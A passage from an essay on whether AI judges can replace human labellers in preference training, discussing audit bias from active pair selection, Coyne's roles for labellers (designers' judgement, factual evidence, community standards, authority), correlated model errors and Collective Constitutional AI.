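Other methods use trusted data without measuring bias. DICE replays older labelled pairs, which gives no information about errors on new prompts. Rentschler and Roberts gave their judge anchor labels on 1% or 10% of prompts, but these were answers to maths problems, which are known with certainty. Preference labels for cooking would be less certain, because two cooks may disagree about which reply is better.

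Developers can also choose which pairs people label. According to Liu and colleagues, a comparison is most informative when the responses differ a lot in the features the reward model uses and the outcome is hard to predict. The effect of unpredictability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one response wins. Other things equal, a pair at 50% is therefore about five times as informative as one at 95%. Choosing pairs this way works well for training but badly for an audit, because a judge probably makes more mistakes on close calls. An audit made up of them would overstate the judge's error rate unless the developer corrected for how the pairs were chosen.

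### What the labels are for

These calculations assume that every human label measures the same thing, but labellers should have whichever of Coyne's three roles suits the question. The examples and roles in the table below are Coyne's, and the last column applies them to machine labels.

| Question | Role of the labellers | Could a model supply the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | Yes, if it matches the designers' own labels |
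| Is this advice on medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, if it is accurate on cases with known answers |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's standards | Only as a prediction, which a survey has to check |
| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | No, but it can apply what people have decided |

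**Extending the designers' judgement** is the easiest role for a model to fill. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, that "we are aligning to our preferences". When hiring labellers, they marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Designers can test a model judge the same way. With 200 response pairs, they could measure an agreement rate of 80% to within about six points, and they can overrule any label they dislike.

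Supporters of AI feedback can also argue that an AI judge can relabel everything as soon as the designers change their minds, while human labellers would need new training. But the designers may be trying to satisfy other people's preferences. If they want whatever home cooks find useful, a judge that copies their guesses about home cooks will also copy any mistakes in those guesses.

On questions of fact, human labellers matter for what they know, so a model that knows more should replace them. The best argument for AI feedback is that labels from less accurate humans only add errors. Someone still has to show that the model is more accurate, which requires cases with reliable answers from experts, records or experiments.

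Extra votes from one model add less than extra votes from different people. If five doctors are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. If one model votes five times and repeats its mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Human feedback is harder to replace for facts about harm. Coyne draws on the argument that people in a situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A model may have been trained on their accounts, but only if they wrote them down.

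**Evidence about a community.** When preference data is used to learn what a community prefers, disagreement is part of the finding. In the audit, the corrected figure was 61%, so 39% of comparisons went the other way, and a label of "A is better" would hide this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar example: if 60% of labellers like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. The paper also cites evidence that models predict minority labellers' preferences poorly even when they predict the majority's well.

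An audit of the average can't detect that. If only 50 of the 500 audited labels came from professional bakers, the corrected estimate for bakers would have a standard error of about six points. Measuring ten such groups as precisely as the overall average would take about ten times as many labels. The model can't supply the missing preferences by itself when the data contains no evidence of a group's taste, as with the reader who loved poems about the sun.

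Supporters of AI feedback argue, with good reason, that the human data it would replace seldom comes from a good survey. Gârbacea notes that existing preference data comes mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. A model that has read thousands of posts from a cooking forum may predict its members' preferences better than a few crowdworkers who have never visited it. This is plausible, and it is a reason to use the model for most of the labels. But because the claim is about the members' preferences, confirming it requires asking some of them.

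A model can't provide authority, because it isn't one of the people whose preferences are at stake. Coyne adds that even a representative group of people probably has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

The best reply is that ordinary labellers don't have this authority. Coyne thinks it implausible that a single labeller has it just by doing the job. Companies usually choose labellers for skill or agreement, and keep the right to discard their answers. Replacing them with a model may therefore take nothing away from the public.

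Supporters can also separate choosing principles from applying them. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles, and a model applies them to individual answers. Coyne accepts that the model then extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'. Involving a representative group is much more practical if its members decide on a list of principles rather than a hundred thousand pairs of answers.

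The weak point is interpretation, because a principle such as "respect the user's choices" doesn't settle whether to warn a cook who insists on using raw eggs. The model has to fill in the meaning from its training text, and Coyne observes that the result may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mix of both. The developer still picks the judge and the wording of its prompt. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand over responsibility in this way while keeping most of the control. One remedy would be to let the representative group audit a random sample of the model's labels, overrule those it disagrees with and rewrite the principle.
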